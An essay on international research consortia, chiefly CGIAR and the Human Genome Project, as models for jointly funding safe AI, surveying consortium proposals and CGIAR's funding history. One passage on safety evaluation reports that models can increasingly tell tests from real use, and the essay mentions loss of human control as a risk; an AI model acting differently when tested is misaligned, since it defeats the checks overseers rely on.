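# International public research consortia and the case for building safe AI as a commons

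## What a public research consortium is, and what a commons in AI would mean

A public research consortium is a lasting arrangement in which several governments, often with foundations, pay for research and share the results. CGIAR, a network of crop and livestock research centres, has worked this way since 1971. The Human Genome Project, which read the human DNA sequence between 1990 and 2003, was similar but shorter-lived. Public agencies paid for it, laboratories in several countries did the work, and anyone could use the data. Could governments also jointly fund the development of safe artificial intelligence and share it?

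In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western AI researchers met in Venice and issued a statement calling AI safety a global public good. As Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wanted states, philanthropists and companies to pay for independent safety research through common funds, which would eventually grow to a third of AI research and development spending. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who took part in Venice, goes further in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), arguing that societies should manage the most powerful AI itself as a global public good. Sharing safety findings and sharing the systems themselves are easy to confuse, but they differ greatly in cost and danger.

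### The two precedents

CGIAR began as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research. By the late 1960s the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations had set up four research centres, including the rice institute IRRI in the Philippines and the maize and wheat centre CIMMYT in Mexico. The foundations would have struggled to keep even those running. Byerlee and Dubin (2009), in *Crop Improvement in the CGIAR as a Global Success Story*, describe how the World Bank then led the creation of a loose group of 17 countries, international organisations and foundations to fund the centres, each of which kept its own board. By 2007 the group had 64 members. Its best-known product is improved seed, which the centres send to countries' own public agricultural research services to test, adapt and release to farmers.

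In the United States, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health paid for the Human Genome Project, and laboratories in other countries joined in. The project produced a reference copy of the human DNA sequence and put it in public databases. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how unpopular the plan was at first. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore guessed that the sequencing would take 100 years, and many biologists expected it to take grant money from small laboratories. In 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to finish sooner and sell access to the data.

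CGIAR is worth studying because it has lasted more than fifty years on voluntary contributions, and the main doubt about a joint venture of governments would be whether it could last. The genome project is relevant because it had a private rival pursuing the same goal, and a public AI laboratory would have several such rivals.

Still, two cases are thin evidence, and nobody picked these two at random. People remember them because they succeeded. Joint ventures that governments discussed and dropped, or that faded after six years, rarely come up in searches for precedents, so we can't tell from these two how often such ventures work. The genome project was nearly one of the forgotten ventures; opponents were still testifying against it in the US Senate in July 1990. Byerlee and Dubin are also sympathetic sources, since both spent decades with the wheat programme whose success they describe.

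Two cases can support only modest conclusions. They can refute a sweeping claim, such as that governments never keep up joint research for long. They also let us observe how a mechanism works, but we would need evidence about AI to know whether it would work the same way there.

### Public goods, club goods and commons

Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, and excludable if the provider can keep people out at reasonable cost. A loaf of bread is both. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces the idea of a public good, which is neither, to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public spending, and gives street lighting and knowledge as examples. In *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, Stiglitz illustrates non-rival use with Thomas Jefferson's image of a person who lets someone light a candle from theirs and is not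 left in the dark. A club good, such as a streaming service, is non-rival but excludable. Common-pool resources, such as fish stocks and groundwater, are rival but hard to keep people from using.

A commons is an arrangement in which a community shares a resource under rules about who may use it and who must maintain it. The term describes this arrangement rather than a property of the resource, and a commons need not be open to everyone.

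| | Seeds | DNA sequence | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | Published results showing which wheat lines resist a disease | The human sequence in an open database | A published method for testing whether a model gives dangerous help |
| Club good | A company's breeding data, open to licensees | Celera's database, open to subscribers | A model that customers can reach only through its maker's paid service |
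| Commons | The wheat trial network, whose members receive seed and send back data | The pool that genome laboratories built under the 1996 Bermuda Principles, by posting new sequence within about a day | A public supercomputer whose hours researchers share under allocation rules |

The wheat network shows how a commons runs in practice. CIMMYT assembles sets of experimental lines, which breeders call nurseries, and ships them to cooperating researchers, who plant them and report traits such as yield and disease resistance. Between 1994 and 2000 it sent out 1.2 million samples to more than 100 countries. Usable data came back for about half of the nurseries. Some of the missing half must be failed trials rather than people taking without giving, but the figure is still relevant to proposals that every recipient of a shared AI model report back on how it behaved. The network also shows that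 a commons can function for decades even when reciprocity is patchy.

A herder who adds a cow to an open pasture gets all of its milk but leaves less grass for everyone, so each herder adds cows until the grass is gone. The problem with knowledge is underfunding rather than overuse. A government that pays for a new discovery bears the whole cost, while everyone benefits, so each government is tempted to wait for another to pay, which economists call free-riding.

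The pasture story comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, and its well-known flaw is that it describes a pasture with no rules, when real shared pastures usually have them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out the reply of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found irrigation systems, fisheries and alpine pastures that communities had looked after for centuries. Ostrom later extended the point to knowledge, with Charlotte Hess. Copying a dataset costs nothing, but the staff who host it, document it and correct its errors have limited time, and somebody has to pay them. In this sense, one can speak of a commons in AI even when the shared resource is a file that anyone could copy.

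### How a frontier model is made, and what "safe" means

A frontier model is an AI model whose general ability is at or near the highest reached at the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During pre-training, the model makes a prediction about the data, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This processing power is called compute.

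The result has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, using human judgement or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right. They then add software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful requests, and release the model. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or make it an open-weight model by publishing the weights for download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

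A finished AI model is a very large file of numbers. Like the genome sequence, it is very expensive to make and cheap to copy, but it is harder to use. A biologist could consult the sequence on an ordinary computer, whereas a large model needs costly chips every time it answers. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) make this their main criticism of open-weight AI, since only a few organisations have the means to run and maintain what everyone is free to download. They propose public infrastructure alongside the open models.

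"Safe" here means that a model does what its makers and users intend, resists misuse, and stays under human oversight. These requirements match two of the three groups of risk that Bengio and colleagues distinguish, malicious use and malfunction, with loss of human control counted as the gravest malfunction. The third group, systemic risks, includes effects on jobs, so a model could meet the definition and still put many translators out of work. The parts of the definition can also conflict, as when a user intends to write malware and a safe model must refuse to help.

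A bigger difficulty for a consortium is that nobody can yet check whether a model meets the definition. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves after release, and they report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Scientists on the genome project knew what a finished sequence would look like, and a wheat breeder can weigh the harvest, but a laboratory building safe AI would have to work out, as part of the job, how to tell whether it had succeeded.

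### What could be held in common

A commons in AI could cover any of three things: safety knowledge (methods, tests and findings), the means of research (compute, data and access to models for study), and finished models. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to assess whether such things meet the definition of a public good. The report comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partners, and its sixteen authors are at Western, Chinese and other institutions.

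A world in which AI does not cause catastrophes is a public good, since everyone benefits and no country can keep another from benefiting, but the tools for getting there are not necessarily public goods. Some parts of that outcome are best-shot goods, which need only one team to succeed. Once a team finds a reliable way to verify a model's behaviour, for example, everyone can adopt it. Other parts depend on the weakest link, because a careless developer in one country can cause harm in all of them. The genome sequence was an almost pure best-shot good. A public laboratory could also aim at best-shot goods, but it would have no obvious way to restrain the least careful developers, and neither CGIAR nor the genome project depended on restraining the least careful party.

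Safety knowledge comes closest to meeting the definition. A finding about how to look inside a model, or how to make it harder to trick, stays just as useful when others use it. Companies can hide such findings for a while, but Blomquist and colleagues expect the findings to spread in a field used to open publication. This leads to the usual underfunding, because a company pays for the work and its competitors share in the benefit.

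Much safety research also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox. They think some safety work can be cleanly separated from capabilities, such as incident procedures, tools for detecting harmful content and shutdown mechanisms. Other work is entangled with them. Making a system more reliable also makes it a better product, and alignment research (the attempt to give a model the aims its makers intend) requires an advanced understanding of AI. They use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as their example of research that serves both ends, but two pages later they list interpretability tools among the things that can be credibly separated. This inconsistency probably reflects the difficulty of the subject more than any carelessness. A government that fears a rival will treat the same research as a capability, and the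 knowledge will then stop being freely shared, whatever its economic properties.

Compute, money and skilled people do not meet the definition of a public good because, as Blomquist and colleagues say, they are both rival and excludable. An hour of chip time used by one team, for example, is unavailable to another. Data can be copied freely, but its owner can restrict access to it. A company decides who can study its model, and each experiment uses up compute. These resources can still be shared, but someone has to buy and ration them, which means running them as a commons. Garrido-Merchán points to two schemes that already pool publicly funded compute for researchers, the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe.

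Whether a finished model is a club good or a public good depends on how its owner releases it. If the weights stay on the maker's servers and customers pay for access, the model is more or less a club good, though a congested one, because every answer takes processing time. If the maker publishes the weights, they become a public good, but the chips needed to run them remain private goods. Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully exclude others, because developers can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and so copy part of its ability. Governments also restrict access, and Blomquist and colleagues cite the US restrictions of January 2025 on transferring AI technology abroad.

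They also have doubts about the framing. A few companies and states hold most of the power to make AI safe, and calling safety a shared good may obscure who is responsible for it. Companies that expect to have to give away their safety research might do less of it. Poorer countries may take the phrase as a request to slow down because of risks that others created. These objections apply more to the label than to joint funding, but they would also apply to a consortium that used the label as its founding idea.

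A consortium could also take an approach between closed and open, and share weights as a commons for members only, under agreed rules. It could release the weights publicly later, but as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.

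## What an international AI consortium would build

Advocates of a joint AI institution often call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have jointly funded since 1954, but they use the phrase for quite different institutions. Some want a laboratory that studies how to make AI safe, others want one that builds general models alongside AI companies, and a few want one that replaces those companies at the frontier. A safety laboratory could publish most of what it found, whereas an institution holding the world's only frontier model would have to guard it closely.

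### Shared safety research

Knowledge about safety is the cheapest of these products and the easiest to share. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, outlines four bodies that states might set up. One, the AI Safety Project, would do only technical safety research. It would be modeled on CERN or ITER, the multinational fusion reactor in France, and would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them plenty of compute. AI developers would let it study their models under negotiated agreements.

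The case for the project rests on free-riding and on scale, since some safety experiments need the largest models and more computing time than most universities can afford. Ho and colleagues also warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need their attention, and that the companies might protect their secrets by refusing access. The access problem seems to me harder to fix with money, since a laboratory that builds no models of its own depends on the goodwill of the companies it studies.

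No group of states has built anything on that scale. The closest working example is the Alignment Project, a research fund launched in July 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The British government announced it with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026 the government said that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, with OpenAI contributing £5.6 million, and that the total had reached £27 million. By then the fund had picked its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

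Even if the whole £27 million went to the first 60 projects, each would get only £450,000 on average, enough to pay a few researchers for a couple of years. The fund would not cover the development of one leading model.

The list of funders is more encouraging than the total, because companies that compete fiercely are paying into a common pool for safety research, which simple free-riding would not predict. But the companies would hardly notice the amounts and get some goodwill in return, so their contributions are weak evidence of what they would do if a consortium needed a hundred times as much. Some grant holders will also be in the awkward position of testing ideas on the products of firms that help fund them.

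The Alignment Project gives grants to existing research groups and doesn't run a laboratory for them. American agencies funded much of the genome sequencing in the same way, but every genome laboratory worked on a piece of the same sequence, whereas sixty alignment projects don't combine into one product. CGIAR's centres also keep staff, seed collections and field sites from one decade to the next, while a grant-funded project ends with its grant.

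### A public laboratory that builds general models

The most detailed design for a public AI developer is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. It proposes a European institution for "trustworthy general-purpose AI" that would study how to make models reliable and how to see what happens inside them, scale up the most promising ideas into leading systems, develop applications for public problems, and work on hardware.

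CFG requires that the institution eventually be able to extend the capabilities of the world's most advanced AI systems, and that it improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the first day. I think these requirements conflict more than CFG acknowledges. A laboratory that must show economic results early will favour work that companies can use soon, and research into why models fail may take years to produce such results.

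CFG bases its management proposal on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Such agencies give programme directors money and wide freedom to fund outside teams. They avoid hiring researchers full-time so they can drop one line of work and start another with different people. CFG proposes managing the open research this way, together with universities and companies. It would add a second track, with in-house teams, because sensitive work needs security and researchers combining several breakthroughs into one system need to exchange ideas quickly.

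The member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of their representatives. Two boards of independent experts would advise them, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. A tiered membership could admit others later without giving them the full benefits of membership. CFG recommends establishing the consortium as a joint undertaking under Article 187 of the EU treaty, like the supercomputing partnership EuroHPC.

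CFG puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Most of this would come from the EU, member countries and large private partners. The rest would come from industry funding for particular programmes, renting out compute and licensing technology.

The licensing income suggests that CFG expects the institution to restrict some of its results, because it couldn't charge for a licence to something it had already given to everybody. CFG also lists model weights among the assets that the institution must protect from theft. The institution would belong to the public, but much of what it made would be a club good, open only to members, partners and paying customers. That may well be the right choice for a powerful model, but it is much more restrictive than posting DNA sequence in an open database within a day.

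CFG's strongest argument is that a public institution could work on reliability for years without having to release a product. Hospitals and manufacturers hesitate to use AI they can't rely on, CFG argues, and European companies trail American ones in adoption by 40 to 70%, so whatever the institution learned would help European industry as well as safety. CFG supports this with a Deloitte figure that organisations which see AI results as reliable are 24% more likely to adopt the technology. I wouldn't put much weight on that number, because organisations that already like AI probably find it more reliable too. We can't use it to estimate how many hospitals would change their minds if a better model arrived.

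A looser proposal is called "Airbus for AI". Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership of French and German aircraft makers, and Spanish and British firms joined later. Each partner made part of the aircraft in its own country, and governments lent money for new models. The partners did not merge their operations into a single company until 2001. An AI version would leave national laboratories and supercomputers where they are and divide the work among them. Governments would like this because each could spend its money at home.

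Pre-training a model is harder to divide among countries than building an aircraft. A British factory can build a wing and ship it to France, but the chips used in pre-training must exchange results constantly, so developers put them in the same place or link them with very fast connections. Other parts of the job are easier to divide. One country could prepare text in its own languages, another could run safety tests, and a third could adapt the finished model for its health service. The partners would still have to agree on who would host the main training run.

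Europe is already trying a distributed institution for research, though not for building a frontier model. *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (Nauka w Polsce, 2026) reports that the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence won a European Commission competition in November 2026 to pilot a virtual institute. It links research centres in 17 countries, including the Polish institute IDEAS. Its structure broadly resembles that of CGIAR, whose centres also keep their own identities while working under a shared name.

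### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They are pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The initiative is the closest thing yet to the public laboratory that CFG and others have called for, though it has a fraction of the money CFG wanted.

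Accounts of its mission vary. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will work on frontier models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, and will start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) says it will study new architectures, such as models of the physical world. Le Fil IA is a French news service whose articles are written by AI programs from other outlets' reporting, so its wording deserves some caution. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes a public-private collaboration among the same seven countries to foster start-ups, and does not mention a laboratory.

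An earlier plan may explain the mixture. In November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission announced a "European Frontier AI Initiative", and EFAI is probably the same project with a new name and more countries. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a favourable commentary on that plan, describes a non-profit that would do risky research which profit-seeking laboratories have little reason to attempt. Once an idea had been shown to work, the non-profit would pass it to new companies funded by private investors. If EFAI has kept that design, it includes both the laboratory and the start-ups.

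The timetable has already slipped, assuming the two are one project. In *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January that the launch was due in late March. The launch came eight months later, and the laboratory has yet to open. The delay is understandable for a venture of seven governments, but it is long for a field that changes as quickly as AI.

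EFAI is a non-profit. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years, alongside the public computing time. The terms "non-profit" and "public-private" don't settle EFAI's legal form. It could be a foundation, an association or a joint undertaking, and these would give governments very different amounts of control. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names one member of EFAI's advisory committee, Piotr Sankowski, who heads IDEAS.

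Its release policy is equally unclear. Le Fil IA calls it a laboratory for open research, but researchers use "open" for publishing anything from papers to code, training data or weights. The founders' aims also give them reasons not to release everything. A government that joins to depend less on American and Chinese technology may not want to give the results to American and Chinese companies, and investors in a start-up usually want it to own something that competitors can't download.

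It is also unclear whether the mission includes safety. CFG liked the earlier plan partly because it promised models that were "more reliable" and "more aligned with our values". Reliability is only part of safety, since a reliable model can still help a criminal. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the early research priorities as training models by rewarding them, agents that carry out tasks on their own, AI for machines in the physical world, and models that predict how their surroundings will change. These mainly add capabilities. CFG was still urging the founders to centre the mission on interpretability, robustness and human control, which suggests that they had not yet done so.

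For now I would count EFAI as a public laboratory that aims to build capable European AI and might also do safety work. So it is good evidence that governments will pool money and compute for AI, but much weaker evidence that they will do so for safe AI.

### A single project with exclusive rights

EFAI will be one laboratory among many. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, instead proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Member states would fund the consortium together and ban everyone else from developing advanced AI. It would work under heavy security, and all the signatories would share in the benefits. Companies could still make narrow AI, such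 as a program that reads X-rays.

The paper argues that competing developers cut corners and that a separate safety laboratory can't stop them, whereas a single institution with the sole right to build the most dangerous systems can take its time. It deliberately leaves aside whether states would accept a ban on all other developers and how they would enforce it.

If states could stop everyone outside a joint laboratory from training advanced AI, that ban would remove most of the danger from racing, even if they never built the laboratory. The laboratory would give states a reason to sign, since members would get a share in it in exchange for giving up their own programmes. The ban would need inspectors well before it needed a laboratory.

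*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, proposes Intelsat as a precedent for countries accepting a shared system for an important technology. Intelsat was the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Eleven countries set it up in 1964 under interim agreements, leaving the permanent terms for later. Members bought stakes and voted in proportion to them. The United States, which had the best technology, began with about 61%. Its share fell as more countries joined, but it kept the largest say. Other countries got a share of the income and a network they could not have built alone.

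In Forethought's version, the United States would again lead, with allied countries as founding members and others able to buy in later. This version is appealing because it is realistic. A country that is ahead won't join a body in which it has one vote among 190, but it might accept partners who bring money and essential parts of the chip supply chain. Those partners would be better off with a minority stake in a joint project than with no stake in an American one.

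Intelsat's exclusivity bound only its members, who agreed not to damage it with competing international systems. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks was harmless, but a rival AGI project would bring back the race that the single project was supposed to end. China seems most likely to start one.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies, rather than a public laboratory, keep developing AI under government regulation, with their shares open to buyers worldwide, including foreign governments. If AI makes these companies enormously valuable, the gains would spread well beyond the countries where they are based. His main argument is that stock markets, company law and property rights already exist, whereas a treaty organisation could take years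 to negotiate, and AGI might arrive first.

Open global investment shares the income from AI but leaves the model as a private good. A pension fund in Ghana with shares in an AI company would get dividends, but no access to the weights and hardly any influence over safety. People with no savings would get nothing unless a government or charity bought shares for them. Still, the proposal is a useful test for the other proposals, because a consortium that mainly aims to spread the wealth has to explain why it needs a laboratory.

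### Which precedent fits which product

| Proposal | Product | Who pays | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Safety methods and findings | States, with developers giving access to models | Mostly everyone |
| CFG's CERN for AI | Reliable general models and the research behind them | EU, member states, companies | Members, partners and licensees |
| EFAI | New kinds of model, and probably start-ups | Governments (in compute) and private investors | Not yet clear |
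| MAGIC | The world's only advanced AI | Member states | Signatories share the benefits |
| Intelsat-style project | The most advanced AI, built by a US-led group | Members, by stake | Members, as part-owners |
| Open global investment | Nothing of its own | Investors anywhere | Shareholders |

The genome project is most like the safety laboratory in how it shared its results, because both produce public goods. It is most like the public model-builder in having a private rival, Celera. A public AI laboratory can't count on both similarities at once, because one that has to guard its weights can't respond to a rival by publishing everything immediately, as the genome project could.

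In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered the Human Genome Project as a model for AI, along with the International Space Station and CERN's Large Hadron Collider. He noted that countries joined such projects mainly to split the cost, and he expected cooperation to be far harder on a technology with enormous consequences for security. The genome sequence gave no country a military advantage, so the project did not test whether its members would have kept sharing if it had.

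CGIAR looks most like a builder that leaves the last steps to others, because its centres hand their work to each country's own research service to finish. A public laboratory could likewise make a general model and let national bodies adapt it to local languages and public services. Ho and colleagues proposed something close to this in another of their four institutions, the Frontier AI Collaborative. This public-private partnership would develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it, including in poorer countries.

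The donors' motives also differ. The governments that founded CGIAR were mostly rich, and they paid for crops that farmers in poorer countries would grow. CFG and the founders of EFAI want Europe to pay for AI that makes Europe stronger. Hürriyet Daily News reports that at the Paris meeting where the seven countries launched EFAI, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies. Such self-interest may well raise more money than generosity, but it gives the members less reason to share what they build with outsiders.

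## How CGIAR is paid for

Whether governments will pay for shared research depends largely on how much of the benefit each of them gets back. Suppose twenty countries can all use a laboratory's results, and every dollar spent there is worth 10 cents to each of them. Each dollar then produces two dollars of benefit, so the countries gain as a group. But a country that spends a dollar on its own gets only 10 cents back.

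If all twenty countries put in a dollar, each gets two dollars back and is a dollar better off. If one stops paying, it still gets $1.90 from the other nineteen dollars and has spent nothing. Dropping out saves a country 90 cents however many others are paying, so if every country reasons this way, none will pay.

A smaller group can still gain more than it pays. If eleven countries each agree to pay a dollar provided the other ten do, each gets $1.10 back, and each of the nine outsiders gets $1.10 without paying. But a group of ten would only break even.

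Now suppose one large country gets $1.20 from every dollar spent and the other nineteen share the remaining 80 cents, about 4 cents each. The large country gains by paying alone. It will probably pay too little, because the best projects come first and returns fall as spending grows. It stops when its own return drops to a dollar. If it still receives 60% of the benefit at that point, the next dollar would have been worth about $1.67 to all twenty countries combined.

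Development banks are another kind of large payer. The World Bank's job is to reduce poverty in all the countries that borrow from it, so it can count a benefit to any of them as a success. The dollar in the first example is therefore worth two dollars to the bank.

CGIAR's early donors mostly paid for crops that others would grow, so their return was partly the satisfaction of seeing less hunger. Governments can still free-ride on this kind of return, because one that wants fewer famines in India benefits whether it pays or another government does.

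### The bargain of 1971

Funding was a problem before CGIAR existed. According to CGIAR's official history (2018), written by a former member of its secretariat, the Rockefeller Foundation first planned to build a rice institute and have Asia's main rice-growing countries pay its running costs. The countries weren't interested. George Harrar of the Rockefeller Foundation took the same commuter train to New York as a Ford Foundation vice president, and the two foundations split the cost of what became IRRI. Ford paid for the buildings, and Rockefeller supplied scientists and operating money.

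By 1971 the four centres needed $10 million a year for their core budgets, and planners expected them to need $16 million by 1975. Each foundation was contributing about $3 million.

The search for other funders had begun in the spring of 1969, when the heads of aid agencies, development banks and foundations met at Bellagio, Italy. Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president, suggested a consortium. The head of USAID, the US aid agency, replied that the United States would consider paying up to a quarter of whatever the group raised. At three more meetings, participants argued over whether to pool their money and how a loose group could provide stable support for long-term research.

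They chose the loose group anyway. They preferred the name "consultative group" to "consortium" because it suggested a less formal commitment. At the first official meeting, in May 1971, 17 of the 28 delegations said they were ready to join. They signed no treaty and set no dues. Each donor would decide every year how much to give and which centres to give it to, with no quotas or common fund. CGIAR's history describes this freedom as one of the main attractions for donors, which is plausible, since a finance ministry risks little by joining a body that can't require it to pay.

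The large donors did attach a condition, because they offered percentages of the total rather than fixed sums. McNamara promised up to $3 million from the Bank, but no more than 10% of the total, so that others would have to pay their share. If the United States had given its full 25% and the Bank its full 10%, each dollar from anyone else would have brought in another 54 cents. In the twenty-country example, that raises a donor's return on each dollar from 10 cents to about 15. The offers made giving more attractive, but a donor would still have got back much less than it gave, so this kind of narrow self-interest can't explain why the other donors paid.

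The Bank also kept some centres from being left without money. A committee of scientists reviewed the centres' budgets, and the other donors chose which centres to fund. CGIAR's secretariat then used the Bank's contribution to cover the shortfalls, usually up to a quarter of any one centre's funding. Anderson and Dalrymple, in *The World Bank, the Grant Program, and the CGIAR*, report that USAID adjusted its grants in a similar way. Together, the two donors supplied over a third of the money, which was enough to stabilise funding across the system.

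Because the Bank filled funding gaps, a centre that raised less elsewhere could get more from it. In the early 1980s, centres found that they could qualify for more by moving projects out of their core budgets, which made their core funding look smaller. A stabilisation fund set up in 1984 had a similar problem. Centres that gained from exchange-rate changes were supposed to pay in, and centres that lost could withdraw money. They reported losses more readily than gains, and by 1991 the fund had practically disappeared. Anderson worked for the Bank and Dalrymple for USAID, and both admired CGIAR, so they had little reason to exaggerate these failings.

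### Five decades of budgets

The annexes to the World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2002), an evaluation by the Bank's own review department, contain yearly accounts for 1988 to 2001. In the table below, the 2024 total and restricted share are approximate and are based on the Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), a report by an American partner and an Australian organisation that promotes such research. The figures for other years come from CGIAR's history. The third column adjusts the sums for US consumer price inflation.

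| Year | Funding, $ million | In 2024 dollars, $ million | Restricted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 21 | 160 | – |
| 1980 | 141 | 540 | – |
| 1988 | 262 | 690 | 32% |
| 1992 | 319 | 710 | 36% |
| 2001 | 337 | 600 | 57% |
| 2010 | 673 | 970 | about 70% |
| 2024 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about two-thirds |

Restricted funding is money that a donor ties to a particular purpose, such as a named project. The recipient decides how to spend unrestricted funding. Up to 2010, the table counts a grant to a centre as unrestricted if it has no further conditions. The 2024 figure isn't strictly comparable because it covers all money given outside the common programmes.

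CGIAR grew fast in the 1970s and then much more slowly. In the 1990s it lost purchasing power just after taking on five more centres. Funding recovered after 2000, helped by the Gates Foundation, which began contributing in 2004 and had given $219 million by 2010. The 2024 budget was 50% larger than the 2010 budget before adjusting for inflation, but had about the same purchasing power. CGIAR's own inflation adjustment is slightly larger than one based on consumer prices. By that measure, the 2010 budget of $673 million was worth $115 million in 1972 dollars, more than five times what the centres started with.

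The Bank's evaluation also shows how the system coped with a sudden loss of funding. Between 1992 and 1994 the United States, the largest donor, cut its yearly contribution by $24 million, or a third, and Canada cut its own by $6 million. The Bank added $12.4 million, Japan about $10 million, and Denmark and the Netherlands another $6 million between them. Total funding dipped in 1993 and passed its old level a year later. Voluntary funding survived the cuts because other donors could and did give more.

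With the rescue, however, the Bank stopped reserving its money for funding gaps and began matching what other donors gave, so that centres would have a reason to raise more. Its money therefore went where other donors chose to give, and no longer made up for what they left out.

### What restricted grants did to the research

A few restricted grants do little harm, because managers can work around them. If a centre would have spent $10 million on wheat anyway and a donor gives it $4 million for wheat alone, the centre can move $4 million of its unrestricted money to something else. This stops working when the grants for a subject exceed what the centre would have chosen to spend on it, or when the centre has no unrestricted money left to move.

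By 2000 the centres were running short of unrestricted money, which they could spend as they chose. It made up a little under half of the $340 million they spent that year. It paid $54 million of their $61 million in management costs, which left $99 million for research of their own choosing. Donors who funded specific projects were using offices, accountants and managers that other donors paid for, so the free-riding that had worried the founders was now happening among paying donors.

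The summary of the World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2003) argues that all this changed what the centres studied. It reports that spending on research to raise farm productivity, such as plant breeding, fell by 6.5% a year after inflation between 1992 and 2001, while spending on policy and the environment rose by 3.1% a year. It concludes that donors rather than scientists had come to set the agenda, and that centres were drifting from research useful in many countries towards local services and development projects. CGIAR's seed collections, with some 600,000 samples, were underfunded. Seed banks are hard to fund through projects because the work of keeping seeds alive is never finished.

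The 6.5% figure probably overstates the change. The accounts in the annexes show $127 million for productivity research in 1992 and $123 million in 2001, a fall of about a fifth after inflation, or some 2% a year. During those years CGIAR changed its bookkeeping to merge its core programme with special projects that donors had paid for separately. Most of the gap between 2% and 6.5% comes from scaling up the earlier spending to allow for this. If the special projects had always included less breeding than the core programme, some of the apparent shift reflects a difference that already existed in 1992.

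Restricted grants were one of several causes. The Bank's management replied that CGIAR had deliberately widened its work to natural resources, on the advice of outside experts and with the support of donors and client countries. The evaluators listed other pressures, including damage to soil and water from intensive farming and the unpopularity of the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s) among voters in some donor countries. Many governments had also neglected their own agricultural research services, and donors asked the centres to do that work instead. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that restricted grants made it harder for scientists to resist these pressures.

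Donors rarely promised unrestricted funding for more than a year, whereas restricted grants often ran for several. A centre director planning a ten-year breeding programme therefore had to choose between money the centre could spend as it liked but might lose the next year, and more dependable money tied to somebody else's project.

Lynam, Byerlee and Moock (2024) later reached a similar conclusion in *The organizational challenge of international agricultural research*. Looking back over fifty years, they found that funding had kept fragmenting in pursuit of short-term payoffs, at the expense of long-term research that serves many countries. By then CGIAR had been trying to fix the problem for more than a decade.

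### The pooled fund and its three windows

In December 2008 CGIAR's members agreed to set up a common fund, and the World Bank's board approved it in January 2010. McNamara had suggested something like it in 1969. Several donors were already pooling money in other fields, such as climate finance, and had promised in the Paris Declaration on aid to coordinate better.

The CGIAR Fund had three windows, which let donors choose how much control to give up. Money paid into Window 1 supported the whole research portfolio, and a council of funders decided how to divide it. Donors to Window 2 chose a research programme, such as the one on rice, which could involve several centres. Donors to Window 3 chose a centre. Donors could also still make grants directly to centres, outside the fund, if the work fitted the common strategy.

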